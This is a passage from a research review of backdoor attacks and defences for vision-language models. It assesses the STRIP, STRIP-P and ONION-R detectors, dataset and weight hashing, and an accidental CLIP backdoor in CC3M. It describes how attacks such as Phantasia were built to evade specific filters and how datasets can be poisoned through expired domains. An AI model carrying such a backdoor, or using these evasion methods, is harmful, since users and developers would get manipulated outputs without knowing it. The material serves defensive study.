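The false alarms would make this version useless in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs carry a trigger. STRIP catches at most 30 of them and flags 990 of the 9,900 clean inputs, so at most 3% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 9%. If STRIP caught 30, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.3% for half the alarms to be real. Each check also takes 100 extra runs of the model.

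*Phantasia* reports much better results with a version called STRIP-P. STRIP-P makes five altered copies of a picture and measures how much the perplexity of the replies varies. The scores varied for clean pictures but were consistently low for nearly all the pictures attacked with AnyDoor and Shadowcast. The Shadowcast result is hard to interpret because that attack works on ordinary photographs.

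The same paper adapts ONION, which looks for words that make a text more surprising. The adapted version, ONION-R, repeatedly deletes suspicious words from the model's replies. It cut the ASR of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. Both attacks insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise normal reply, and their inventors had presented them as stealthy. A fluent refusal or a plausible false description contains far fewer suspicious words for such a filter to detect.

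Phantasia's backdoor evaded ONION-R completely and STRIP-P in some tests. Its designers built the attack specifically to pass these two checks, so the result is little evidence about dataset filters or repairs to the weights. Huang and colleagues left a similar gap by testing only checks on inputs, under the assumption that the attacker controls the training. In text-only tests, the original ONION removed none of their trigger words from the instruction and 12.1% from the message. IMBERT, which removes words that receive unusual attention, left the attack success rate above 95%.

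Newer defenses target LVLMs directly. Liu and colleagues list three, PurMM, SRD and CleanSight, which change either the input or the model's internal computation. These defenses add processing to every query and leave the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without them is still exposed.

### Known sources and file hashes

Web datasets often consist of captions and links to pictures, so someone can change the pictures later. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* cites earlier work showing that an attacker could cheaply poison 0.01% of such a dataset by buying expired web domains. The paper also reports links that had broken or changed without an attack. Its researchers could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, and some links led to a notice that the image was no longer available, paired with the original caption.

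A cryptographic hash would catch such changes. It is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel value gives a different code. If the curator publishes a hash for every picture, anyone who downloads the dataset can reject files that don't match. The check can't detect pictures that were poisoned before the curator computed the hashes, and it also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as recompression. A record of who contributed each example helps with the first problem, since a developer who finds one poisoned example can then examine everything else from that contributor.

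Hashes are just as useful for model weights. Yang and colleagues point out that anyone can compare a model's frozen encoder and language model with the official releases. This would immediately expose an altered encoder like BadVision's, even if the defender didn't know its trigger. The connector is harder to check because legitimate fine-tuning changes it too, so a defender would need PSR, OrthoPurify or a connector trained on data from a known source.

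### Backdoors found outside the laboratory

The clearest case in these studies of a backdoor outside an experiment appears to be accidental. The CLIP detector's developers found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption, while ranking outliers in CC3M. They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than many deliberate attacks on CLIP need.

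To test whether models had learned the link, the researchers used a version of Neural Cleanse to compute a trigger for that caption. The trigger worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures with their own CLIP model, and on 98.9% with a public OpenCLIP model trained on the larger dataset CC12M. They conclude that both models contain an unintentional backdoor. The success rates alone don't prove this, because a computed pattern can sometimes steer a clean model too, but the hundreds of repeated pictures make the explanation plausible. Checking the hash would not have helped anyone who downloaded the public model, because the official file itself had the problem.

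Huang and colleagues cite a deliberate case, PoisonGPT, in which a security company uploaded a tampered text-only model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a demonstration. None of the attack and defence studies discussed here reports finding a deliberately backdoored LVLM, or a deliberately poisoned instruction dataset, in real use. But these studies did not survey public models, so such cases may exist unnoticed.
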